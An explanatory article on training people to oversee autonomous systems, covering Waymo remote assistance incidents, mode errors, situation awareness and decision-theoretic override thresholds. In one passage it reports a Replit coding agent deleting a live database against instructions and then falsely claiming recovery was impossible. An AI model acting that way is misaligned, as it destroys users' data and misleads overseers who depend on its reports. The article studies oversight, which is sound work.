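# Training people to oversee autonomous systems: system states, override decisions and accountability

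## What an oversight operator does

An oversight operator monitors an autonomous system while it runs and intervenes when needed. The system may be a car, a ship, an aircraft on autopilot, a chemical plant or an AI model that answers students' questions. The work and the operator's level of control differ a good deal between these settings, but in all of them the operator watches a system that is usually right and acts when it is wrong. Researchers studied this kind of work in aviation, nuclear power and factories for decades before driverless cars reached public roads.

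### One request for help

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi with nobody in it stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus on the other side of the road. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law forbids drivers to pass a bus showing these signals, and the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

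This sequence comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

A remote assistant at Waymo has a fairly narrow job, which is to answer questions from cars. About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Typical shifts last nine hours. No assistant watches a particular car. When a car's software meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, and a dispatching program passes it to a free assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a 3D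 picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video, according to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024). The reply may be a yes or no, a note that a lane is closed, or a suggested path. The assistant then returns to the pool to wait for another request. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), one of seven that robotaxi and trucking companies sent in answer to his questions, puts the average time from request to reply at "a matter of seconds".

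*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of work as a loop in which the operator monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do (which may be nothing), intervenes, and then monitors the effect. In Austin, the operator monitored the bus on a screen, and the risk was that a child might be crossing. The operator had to decide whether to answer "yes", answer "no" or look for longer, and the one-word answer was the intervention.

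Gaube and colleagues distinguish monitoring failures in which the operator lacks the information, has it but fails to notice it, or notices it but misreads it. Any of these could explain the wrong answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) suggests that a slow connection may have given the assistant an outdated picture. That seems unlikely if the connection was working normally, because Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres, and the bus stood there long enough for several cars to pass.

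Other requests demand much more of the assistant. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, an assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Many requests can also arrive at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo had 829 vehicles in the affected area over eleven hours. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm first. Waymo acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed some responses. One assistant for 43 cars is enough only when the cars need help at different times.

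### The main roles

A remote assistant is one of several kinds of oversight operator. The table lists the roles that appear most often in research and regulation.

| Role | What the person watches | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| In-vehicle test driver | The road and the car, continuously, from the driver's seat | Take over steering and braking at once |
| Remote assistant | One vehicle's cameras and sensor picture, usually after a request | Give information, advice or new goals |
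| Remote driver | Live video from one vehicle | Steer, brake and accelerate from a distance |
| Pilot | Instruments, autopilot settings and flight path | Change the settings or fly by hand |
| Ship or plant operator | Readings and alarms from many pieces of equipment | Adjust, take manual control or shut down |
| Reviewer of algorithmic decisions | Single outputs, such as a flagged scan or a ranked job application | Accept, correct or reject the output |
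| Supervisor of AI agents | Logs and results of software that carries out tasks in many steps | Stop the work, correct it or change the instructions |

California DMV's *Order to Adopt* legally defines the three road roles and distinguishes an assistant from a driver by who brakes and steers in real time. In practice, one person may act as both during a shift. Tesla's letter to Senator Markey describes operators who mostly advise the car but may, as a last resort, take direct control of one that is barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph. Aurora's specialists can only advise its driverless trucks, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), and a truck that gets no reply carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

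Waymo says its assistants are not drivers. Koopman disagrees in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, calling them remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. Software did keep control of the steering and brakes in Austin, as Waymo says, but the car made an illegal manoeuvre after an assistant in Michigan gave a one-word answer. For training, the consequences of an operator's answer matter more than the job title, so a person in that position needs to know the law on school buses as well as any driver does.

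A test driver watches all the time and can catch a mistake that the car's software has not recognised, whereas a Waymo assistant looks only when the software sends a request. If the software misinterprets a scene with high confidence, it sends no request, and no human sees the scene until afterwards. Waymo says that the car handles collision avoidance alone and that requests to assistants are not meant to help with it.

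### Approval and correction

A hospital that uses software to read scans could hold every report until a radiologist signs it, or it could let the software send reports straight to the ward while a radiologist monitors them and withdraws the bad ones. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the signature constitutive, because the process produces nothing without it. The power to withdraw a report is corrective, because the process finishes unless someone intervenes. Engineers often call the first arrangement a human "in the loop" and the second a human "on the loop".

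An important difference between operators who must approve reports and operators who can only correct them is what happens when they do nothing. If approval is required, an unsigned report waits and the queue grows. This puts the operator under steady pressure to say yes, and signing can become a reflex, a failure known as rubber-stamping. An operator who can only correct reports has to notice a wrong one in time, or it goes out. The absence of a correction doesn't show whether the operator checked carefully or was looking elsewhere.

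Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) report in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that, under this taxonomy, only the corrective role counts as human oversight proper, because routine approval provides no oversight. This seems too strict as a guide to training, since a radiologist who reads each scan before signing does catch errors. The taxonomy's warning that a compulsory signature guarantees nothing by itself is more convincing.

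Robotaxis fall somewhere between the two arrangements. A car run by Motional, another of the seven companies, stops when it meets an unusual situation and sends an agent its proposed plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, and the software carries it out only if the way is clear at that moment. Waymo says its cars depend even less on human assistants, because the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an assistant answers and can reject the answer. All seven companies told Senator Markey's office that their software would disregard dangerous advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reasonably cites the Austin incident as grounds for doubt, since the car had stopped correctly and then acted on a wrong answer. Assistants who trust the software to filter out mistakes also have less reason to check their answers.

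Baum and Laux also ask whether the operator's judgement is independent of the system's. For example, the 3D picture on the assistant's screen contains what the car has detected, so an object that the car has missed will presumably be missing from the picture too. The camera video does not depend on what the car detects, so an assistant who checks it first has a better chance of seeing what the software missed.

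### Single outputs, patterns and compliance

The operator described so far handles one event at a time. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers. Their framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers, and their main example is software that checks head CT scans for bleeding.

In real-time oversight, an operator acts on single outputs before they do harm. For example, a radiologist might correct the software's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people review results in aggregate, often over days or weeks, and change the system or how it is used. A safety officer might notice that false alarms are rising, and a committee might then restrict the software to certain groups of patients. In compliance oversight, people enforce law and contracts. A compliance officer who reads patient reports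 can order the developer to retrain the model. One person can hold several of these roles. The radiologist who corrects a report can also flag the error to the people who watch for patterns. Unless someone does, the software will keep making the same mistake.

The school-bus case shows why the layers of oversight depend on one another. An assistant in Novi could not have known from a single request that Waymo cars had been passing stopped buses in Austin since the start of the school year. The school district recorded the incidents with cameras on its buses and reported them. The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an evaluation in October 2025, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. The wrong answer in January came after that recall. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November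 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

Some oversight does not happen in real time. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each tutor read at least five anonymised conversation logs a week and wrote feedback on the AI's behaviour. The tutors could not stop bad answers, because the students had already read them. Faas and colleagues expect delayed review to become more common as AI agents do more work than anyone can watch live. Gaube and colleagues likewise suspect that real-time oversight may be infeasible for groups of interacting AI systems.

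The Gaube framework is a tool for working out who should do what. Its creators tried it by filling in templates for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Finding this on paper is useful, but the exercise did not measure whether the framework helped anyone catch more errors.

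### Two ways to go wrong with a machine

Human-factors researchers distinguish two errors people make when they rely on automation. An omission error is missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. For example, the CT software fails to highlight a bleed, so the radiologist passes the scan as clear. A commission error is following a system's wrong recommendation, as when the software marks a bleed that does not exist and the radiologist orders treatment the patient does not need.

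To avoid omission errors, an operator has to look for problems the system has not flagged, which takes time on every case. Avoiding commission errors instead requires checking the system's output against independent evidence.

The Austin answer fits neither description, because the software sent the human assistant the right question without recommending an answer, and the assistant answered it wrongly. The mistake comes closer to a false override, which is an override of a system that was acting correctly. The car had stopped as it should, and the answer caused it to move again. Training that teaches only distrust of the machine would not have helped that assistant.

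### Bainbridge's problem

The central difficulty of this job is that automation leaves the operator the rare, hard cases and removes the daily practice needed to handle them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial process control, and argued that automation may expand the operator's problems rather than eliminate them. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, which tend to be routine, and leave the operator responsible for abnormal conditions that the designers could not foresee or solve. But people learn to control a process by controlling it, and their skill fades without use. A very reliable system may therefore need more investment in training than a mediocre one.

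The robotaxi letters give some recent examples. In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The software can now get around most of these, and they account for about 6% of interactions. Motional does not say whether the remaining requests are harder. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training, so the first agent to need it will have only practised with it.

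Remote assistance also offers a partial answer to Bainbridge. A plant operator may wait years for one plant to fail, whereas 70 assistants share the difficulties of 3,000 cars, so each gets more practice than a lone driver in one car would. The difference cannot be calculated because all seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their assistants step in. Pooling does not help with events that are rare across the whole fleet, and it does not carry over easily to AI agents. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an essay by the software practitioner ufried, applies Bainbridge's argument to these agents: a person who once wrote the code or the report now monitors an agent that writes it, and may slowly lose the ability to tell whether the work is good.

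Training therefore has to teach what operators no longer learn from daily work. An operator needs to know the system state, meaning the system's current condition, including its faults and what it will do next. The operator also needs to know when and how to override the system, and who is accountable for the result. Accident investigations show in detail how people without this knowledge failed, but they cover only cases that ended badly. Controlled experiments can test whether a particular kind of training changes what people do, but they usually last an hour or two, with nothing at stake. Override records and operators' own accounts come from real work, but it is often hard to establish afterwards who was right.

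## What operators must know about system states

An operator can step in at the right moment and still give the wrong command, because the same button often does different things in different system states. Most of the theory about this problem comes from airliner cockpits, where researchers were documenting it by the 1980s.

### Mode errors

A mode is a setting or phase of operation in which the system follows a particular set of rules. An operator makes a mode error by doing what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote that controls both a television and a video recorder. A viewer presses the VCR button to start a film. When the phone rings, the viewer presses "mute", but nothing happens because "mute" is a television command and the remote is still in VCR mode. The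 remote doesn't show its mode, so viewers have to remember which mode button they pressed last.

Modern automation can change mode without a command from the operator. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argue that the older idea of mode error is inadequate for such systems. They studied airline pilots using the flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner from take-off to landing. It changes mode when the pilot selects a new one, but also when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. Pilots therefore have to keep track of mode changes they did not select and anticipate the next one. Sarter and Woods call this ability mode awareness.

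A pilot's own command can also have an unexpected effect. On one airliner, selecting a lower altitude within 200 feet of the previous target puts the aircraft into a mode called "open descent", in which the engines go to idle and the autopilot ignores any programmed altitude limits. Otherwise, the pilot must also pull a knob to enter this mode. This unexpected mode change contributed to a fatal crash at Bangalore in 1990.

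An autopilot mode error can cause harm without any further action by the pilot, whereas a mode error in a word processor does no harm until the user types something. The aircraft can fly on for a long time in an unintended mode before anything looks wrong. Equipment failures also cause changes that the crew did not command. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation*, a page on an aviation safety reference site, describes automation that disconnects after a fault and leaves the pilots to fly. The alarm then identifies the condition but not the right response, which the crew must already have learned.

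Sarter and Woods attribute the pilots' difficulties to mistaken mental models and to displays that make the system's state hard to read. On one cockpit display, for instance, a vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as a flight path angle of 2.5 degrees. Training can correct a mistaken mental model, but it helps much less with a display like that.

### Situation awareness and its limits

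In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Suppose a delivery robot has stopped and a warning light is on. An operator at the first level notices the light. An operator at the second level understands that the robot stopped because a sensor failed, and one at the third foresees that it will soon pull over. The operator's mental model is the lasting knowledge that makes the second and third levels possible.

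The levels are useful to trainers because failures at each level need a different remedy. Operators who never looked at the light need practice in scanning the screen, while those who saw it but did not know what it meant need to learn how the system works. Endsley names attention and working memory as the critical limits on situation awareness. SKYbrary also warns that pilots who always fly with automatic thrust can quickly lose the habit of scanning their speed.

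Knowing a system well is sometimes not enough, as Degani found on a rainy night drive. He had set the cruise control at 40 mph in slow traffic, then pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten that the cruise control was on. He lifted his foot to coast down the ramp, and just below 40 mph the cruise control took over again with a jolt. He lost control of the car as it entered a junction, which was luckily empty.

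According to Andre and Degani, predicting what a machine will do next requires a correct model of its states and transitions, perception of the events that trigger those transitions, and knowledge of the current state. Degani had lost track of the car's state, and the car did not display it. Its switches were in the same position whether or not a set speed was waiting to take effect. Without remembering what had happened earlier, even a driver with a perfect model could not have told whether the car would coast or surge. Andre and Degani conclude that the display should show the current state so that the user does not have to remember it. This is consistent with Endsley's point about working memory.

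### A delivery vehicle with six states

The same problem can arise in a much newer kind of system, such as a hypothetical small driverless delivery vehicle with a remote operator and six states. The table gives the transitions between these states, except for the emergency stop, which works the same way in every state.

| State now | Trigger | Next state | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Someone is crossing or may be about to | Yielding | Software |
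| Driving | The front sensor fails its self-check | Degraded sensor | Software |
| Driving | The software finds no acceptable path | Requesting help | Software |
| Yielding | The person crosses or walks away | Driving | Software |
| Yielding | The front sensor fails its self-check | Degraded sensor | Software |
| Yielding | The operator presses Resume | Driving, if the sensors show an empty lane | Operator |
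| Yielding | 60 seconds pass | Requesting help | Software |
| Degraded sensor | The sensor restarts | Driving | Software |
| Degraded sensor | The operator presses Resume | Degraded sensor, but moving at walking pace without the front sensor | Operator |
| Degraded sensor | 30 seconds pass with no restart and no command | Moving to a minimal risk condition | Software |
| Requesting help | The operator sends a path | Driving | Operator |
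| Requesting help | The operator takes control | Under remote control | Operator |
| Requesting help | Two minutes pass with no reply | Moving to a minimal risk condition | Software |
| Under remote control | The operator hands control back | Driving | Operator |
| Under remote control | The video link fails | Moving to a minimal risk condition | Software |
| Moving to a minimal risk condition | The vehicle has stopped and the operator takes control | Under remote control | Operator |

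Ten of these sixteen transitions happen without a command from the operator, and one of the ten is particularly dangerous. Suppose the vehicle stops because a woman is standing at the kerb. The operator's screen shows the camera video, a speed of zero, the word "Stopped" and a Resume button. If the operator presses Resume, the software treats this as confirmation that she isn't going to cross, and the vehicle sets off if its sensors show an empty lane.

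Suppose mud covers the front sensor while the vehicle is waiting. The screen still correctly shows "Stopped", because the vehicle was already stationary. But if the operator selects Resume, the vehicle will creep forward without the sensor that covers the lane ahead. If a child has stepped off the kerb below the camera's view, the vehicle may hit the child, whereas a working sensor would have kept it still.

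### What the operator has to learn

Operators first need to know the current state, since it determines what Resume will do. "Stopped" describes the vehicle's motion and could apply in several states, so operators have to learn to look for the state itself.

Operators also need to know why the vehicle entered a state, because the same state can have different causes. If the vehicle requests help because roadworks block every path, the operator can reasonably send it a new one. But if it requests help because it has yielded to a person for 60 seconds and the person is still there, a new path might lead straight towards them.

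An operator who knows the next transition can tell how much time there is and whether to act at all. After a sensor fault, the vehicle will begin to pull over within 30 seconds if the operator does nothing. Someone who doesn't know this may press Resume just to clear the road. Technicians also need to know that a yielding vehicle may start moving at any moment, so that they don't reach under it.

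The operator must also know which commands are available in each state and what each one does there. For example, remote control is unavailable while this vehicle is yielding. Many pilot training programmes teach a routine for this, which SKYbrary gives as "confirm, activate, monitor, intervene": check that the correct mode is selected, activate it, watch what the aircraft does, and step in if that is not what you wanted. Here, the first step would have the operator check for a sensor fault before touching Resume.

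The operator needs to know how old the data are and how far to trust them. If the vehicle reports its state every five seconds, the screen may show "Yielding" for almost five seconds after the sensor has failed. At 18 km/h, a vehicle covers 25 metres between two reports. A failed sensor can also leave an empty space in the picture of the road, which an operator may easily mistake for an empty lane.

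### When the system has learned from data

The table of system states is complete because people wrote its rules. The software that judges whether a pedestrian at the kerb "may be about to" cross typically learns from many examples, and nobody can list every situation in which it will give the right answer. An operator can therefore be certain that the vehicle is in the driving state without knowing whether the software has detected the pedestrian. Most automated vehicles combine a written set of states with learned perception, so their operators need to understand both.

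Gaube and colleagues name opacity and changes in performance over time among the main challenges for people who oversee AI. Model drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as inputs shift, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or when winter brings snow to streets that the developers filmed in summer. An update can also change performance overnight. If an operator has learned over several months that a vehicle always stops for wheelchairs, that may no longer be true after an update. Operators therefore need to know which version is running, what has changed, and which of their expectations nobody has checked since.

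Many learned systems attach a confidence score to each output. The head CT software gives the probability that a scan shows bleeding. Its scores are well calibrated if about 90 of every 100 scans marked "90%" show bleeding. But calibration depends on the data. Of every 100 scans marked "90%", about 90 might show bleeding at the hospital where the developers tested the software, but only 70 at a hospital with different equipment. Radiologists at both hospitals would see the same "90%". A low score is a good reason to look more closely, but a high score does not justify skipping the review unless someone has checked the scores on local patients.

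Some errors cannot be detected by anyone who sees one case at a time. Suppose the CT software normally misses 5% of bleeds, and an update doubles this to 10%. A radiologist who sees 20 patients with bleeds a month should expect one miss before the update and two after it. But at the old rate, chance alone would produce two or more misses in about 26% of months. At the new rate, about 39% of months would still have at most one. The radiologist cannot tell from experience that anything has changed, even if every miss is eventually discovered. A safety officer who collects results from 50 such radiologists would see misses rise from about 50 to about 100 a month, which is hard to overlook.

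The same is true of unfair treatment of a group, which generally shows only across many decisions. Training cannot teach a person to see such patterns in single outputs, but it can teach them to ask for the combined figures, which are part of the system state.

### Deep understanding or reliable rules

People who design training disagree about how much operators should know about a system's mechanism. Some argue that operators need a deep model of it, because rules don't cover unfamiliar situations. Others argue that reliable rules for predicting the system's behaviour are enough. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, point out that almost everybody could dial an overseas call, although very few people knew how the telephone system worked.

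In one experiment, 40 volunteers learned ten procedures for making a light flash on a panel of switches. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half was first told that the panel fired the phasers of the Starship Enterprise, and studied a diagram of how energy flowed from the power switch through a booster and two accumulators to the weapon. This second group learned each procedure 28% faster on average, got 80% of the test trials right against 67% for the rote group, and found far more shortcuts.

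However, the diagram took about 19 minutes to learn and saved only about 13 minutes over the ten procedures, so its value lay in better recall and flexibility. Learning it also made people more likely to conclude wrongly that the device could not fire and never press the button.

Kieras and Bovair argue that the phaser story helped because people could work out the steps from it, even though it didn't explain how an accumulator works. In a second experiment, volunteers who knew the diagram inferred the procedures in almost the minimum time, while the others found them by trial and error. On this account, the relevance of knowledge to choosing an action matters much more than its depth.

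*Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (Morris, 1983) is a harder test of the view that operators need a deep model of the system. Volunteers ran a simulated production plant after learning its principles, its operating procedures, both or neither. A written test showed that the lessons changed what people knew. But learning the principles had no apparent effect on how well they ran the plant, while learning the procedures made their control steadier. The groups did not differ in diagnosing unfamiliar failures, where a deep model should have helped.

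Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, found more support for teaching system knowledge. They gave two groups six hours of training on a simulated cabin air system. The group whose training stressed how the system worked did better at the main control task, especially when faults were complex or less familiar. The group whose training stressed procedures did better at the lower-priority tasks, and loud noise disturbed them less. The two studies used different simulations and lessons, so they may not conflict. Together they suggest that system knowledge can help with unfamiliar faults, but not reliably.

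People may learn principles and procedures separately and never connect them. In *Training for Generalization* (2018), Billman, Catrambone and colleagues taught both to 27 aerospace students who operated simulated space station equipment. One group had exercises that matched steps in a procedure to parts of a diagram, and the other studied the same material piece by piece. When the students had to write a procedure for a new task, the first group's median score was 15 and the second's was 5. The result is promising but tentative, because the study was small and exploratory, and the groups' success rates differed significantly on only one of the five tasks that involved running procedures.

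Sarter and Woods found that some pilots in a flight simulator could describe the active modes afterwards but had not used that knowledge while flying. They call such knowledge inert and recommend training people to apply it in realistic situations.

This evidence suggests that operators need a shallow model of the system, tied closely to the commands they can give. The operator of the delivery vehicle should know which sensor covers which area, and that the picture on the screen depends on those sensors. Anyone who knows this can work out why Resume is risky after a sensor fault. Knowing how the sensor measures distance does not help with that decision. Rules are still valuable in common situations and under stress.

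Operators cannot expect to understand in depth how learned software works, because even its developers usually cannot trace why it produced a particular output. Instead, it helps them to know what information the software receives, what kinds of cases its developers tested, and where it has failed before.

### What better displays can do

Designers could reply that a better-built system would make much of this teaching unnecessary, and they would be partly right. The trouble with Resume disappears if the vehicle has two buttons, one labelled "Go if lane is empty" and the other "Creep without front sensor". An hour of training on the old button would probably work less well, and every new operator would need it.

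Sarter and Woods recommend first reducing the number and complexity of modes. For modes that must stay, they suggest signalling changes by sound or touch, since operators are often looking elsewhere, and showing what the system has done and is likely to do next. Heymann and Degani, in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces*, propose a formal procedure for generating both the interface and the user manual. Treating the two together makes sense because the manual or the instructor has to supply whatever the screen leaves out.

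Actual displays lag behind these ideas. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 publications and found that displays usually show the mode as a word or two on a screen, with no common vocabulary, so one system's label may be "assist" and another's "supervised". Adding more information can easily overload the user. SKYbrary describes a similar problem in cockpits, where attention to mode labels can distract pilots from the flight path. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues see more promise in displays that predict what the system will do, which would reduce the need for separate mode indicators. Most of the studies they reviewed took place in simulators or laboratories, and only one followed users in everyday life for a long period, so it is unclear how well any of these displays work after months of routine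 use.

A better display also cannot show a fault the software has not detected. If the delivery vehicle fails to recognise the woman at the kerb, its screen will correctly show "Driving", and the operator can catch the mistake only by watching the camera video.

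## When to override: authority, time and the cost of being wrong

Suppose the operator of the delivery vehicle sees the woman at the kerb on the video and thinks the software has missed her. If the software has detected her and is about to slow down, stepping in wastes time and may cause other problems. If it has missed her and the operator waits, she may be injured. The operator also has several ways to step in, and some would not help her.

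### Five ways to step in

The mildest override is to reject an output. A radiologist who deletes from a report a bleed that the software wrongly flagged leaves the software running for the next patient. This works well as long as nobody has acted on the output. After that, the operator has to reverse the result, which may be hard to do or hard to judge. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Replit coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025 despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, and an operator who believed it would have given up too early.

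An operator can also change the system's goal and let it carry on. In the Santa Monica case, the Waymo assistant directed the car out of the traffic lane where the NTSB reports it had stopped, while the software still did the driving. That is fine when the destination was the problem, but a new route won't help a vehicle that can't detect the woman at the kerb.

Taking manual control transfers decisions from the software to the operator. It suits cases where the software cannot detect the problem, but the operator needs to know what is currently happening in the scene, and needs practised skill and a few seconds to get ready. Stopping the system takes less skill, since the operator doesn't have to know what went wrong.

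Finally, an operator can escalate the decision to someone with more authority or knowledge. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists this kind of delegation as a form of intervention, alongside overwriting decisions and changing inputs. The system carries on while the operator waits for a reply, so escalation is not in itself an override. For the woman at the kerb, only braking by hand or stopping the vehicle would be quick enough.

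### When stopping is dangerous

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, and could not move. Police suspected a system failure and reported no injuries. Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. GDN Online reported that the doors opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic. Stopping is usually safer than driving on with a malfunctioning system, but on an expressway other vehicles could hit the stopped car with passengers still inside.

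Stopping also does more harm when many vehicles do it at once. Automated vehicles generally stop and request remote help when their software can't determine how to proceed, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) after the San Francisco power cut. One stopped car holds up a lane, but a power cut can stop hundreds at the same time. Koopman called the result an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire.

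Waymo responded that night by changing its cars' goal. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo has since begun giving them information about power cuts so that they hesitate less.

Some systems cannot stop safely. An airliner has to keep flying, and a ship that shuts down its engines in a narrow channel will drift. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, takes account of this by requiring that operators of high-risk AI can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Operators therefore have to learn what the stop button does in each setting, such as whether it makes a vehicle pull over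 at the next exit or brake in its lane.

### The threshold for an override

An operator rarely knows for certain that a system is wrong. Decision theory offers a rule for acting under this uncertainty, using four quantities:

- p is the probability that the system is wrong.
- M is the harm that follows if it is wrong and nobody intervenes.
- F is the cost of a false override.
- q is the chance that an override prevents the harm.

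If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is pM. If the operator overrides, the system may have been right, which adds an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Or it may have been wrong and the override may fail, which adds p(1 − q)M. Comparing the two totals shows that overriding costs less on average when

p > F / (F + qM)

Suppose an error left alone does 50 units of harm and a false override does 2. If an override always prevents the harm from an error, overriding does less expected harm than not overriding once the probability of an error exceeds 2/52, or 3.8%. If an override works only half the time, that threshold rises to 2/27, or 7.4%.

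These thresholds are low, so an operator who waits until the system is probably wrong will wait far too long. Someone who acts exactly at the 3.8% threshold will override a correct system 25 times out of 26, which is still no worse than doing nothing. A manager who treats each false override as a mistake would teach operators to step in too late.

Doctors have used the same reasoning to decide when to treat a patient who may not be ill. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Replacing H with F and B with qM gives the override rule. They also derive a form for treatments that have the same side effects in sick and healthy patients. Many overrides are similar, since taking over a car causes a delay whether or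 not its software was wrong. The threshold then becomes F/(qM), which is 4% or 8% in the example. The difference between the two forms is small here but grows as F approaches qM.

The result depends heavily on the chosen costs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the rule to software that decides whether a donated kidney stays in the usual order of offers. It tests seven ratios between the costs of the two possible mistakes, from 0.1 to 9. As the ratio rises, the probability needed to keep a kidney in the usual order falls from 91% to 10%. An operator can't settle this ratio mid-shift, so the organisation has to set it beforehand.

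"Override threshold" has a different meaning in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), where p is the human's readiness to intervene and the threshold depends on the penalties for handing control to the human or back to the robot. Numbers from that model do not measure how likely the robot is to be wrong.

### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose a system makes one error in every 1,000 actions, and a warning sign, such as a sudden jump in the vehicle's planned path, appears in 90% of errors and 5% of correct actions. In 100,000 actions, there will be 100 errors, of which 90 show the sign. But 4,995 of the 99,900 correct actions also show it. When the operator sees the sign, the chance of an error is therefore 90 in 5,085, or about 1.8%.

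That is below the 3.8% threshold, even though the sign accompanies nearly every error. A second sign that is equally good and independent of the first changes the picture. Both signs appear in 81 errors and about 250 correct actions, which raises p to 24%. Trainers can turn this into a rule that needs no arithmetic on the job: after one sign, look for another, and after two, act. (An operator's own skill at detecting errors can be described with the same two rates.)

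The rule holds only for these figures. If an update raises the error rate to one in 100, a single sign brings p to about 15%, and the operator should act on it. If an error does 500 units of harm instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.4%, and one sign is also enough. If the harm exceeds about 2,000 units, the operator should override every action without waiting for a sign, so nobody should be running the system.

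When errors come in clusters, a recent error is a sign that more may follow. Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent that tried to read a script from the wrong location, although its own earlier search had found the right one. Later it reported that a piece of setup was missing from a file that plainly contained it. In 163 sessions of this kind and 950 runs of a second set of tasks, statistical models that tracked past errors predicted new ones better than models that ignored them. The analysis is exploratory, and the error labels are provisional.

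Clustered errors can justify taking over for a while instead of correcting one action. Yan and colleagues trained a program to make this choice in a simulation. It kept a human in charge 0.9% of the time when errors triggered further errors at half the baseline strength, and 73.6% of the time at 1.5 times the baseline. The fixed cost of human work mattered about as much, since raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times the baseline cut the human share from 76% to 14%. The model covers sustained shifts of control, not emergency overrides.

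### The time budget

The chance of preventing harm usually falls while the operator looks for a second sign. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 0.25 seconds between its cars and its assistants abroad. If a remote driver with that delay took 2.5 seconds to react, a car moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) would travel 41 metres before the driver pressed the brake. It would travel 45 metres before the command reached it, if the delay is the same in that direction, and firm braking at 5 metres per second squared would add about 22 more.

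If a child steps out 40 metres ahead, this driver cannot help. That makes q zero in the formula and the threshold 100%, so no amount of evidence justifies relying on the override. This is a good reason for Waymo's policy of not asking its assistants to avoid collisions.

Most of the 41 metres comes from human reaction time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found average one-way delays of between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds among robotaxi companies, and a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. Even in that worst case, the vehicle travels only 7.5 metres during the delay. The 2.5-second reaction time also assumes that the driver is already watching the road. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over a vehicle. At 15 metres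 per second, the vehicle would travel 405 metres in that time, so a faster network would do little to help a distracted operator.

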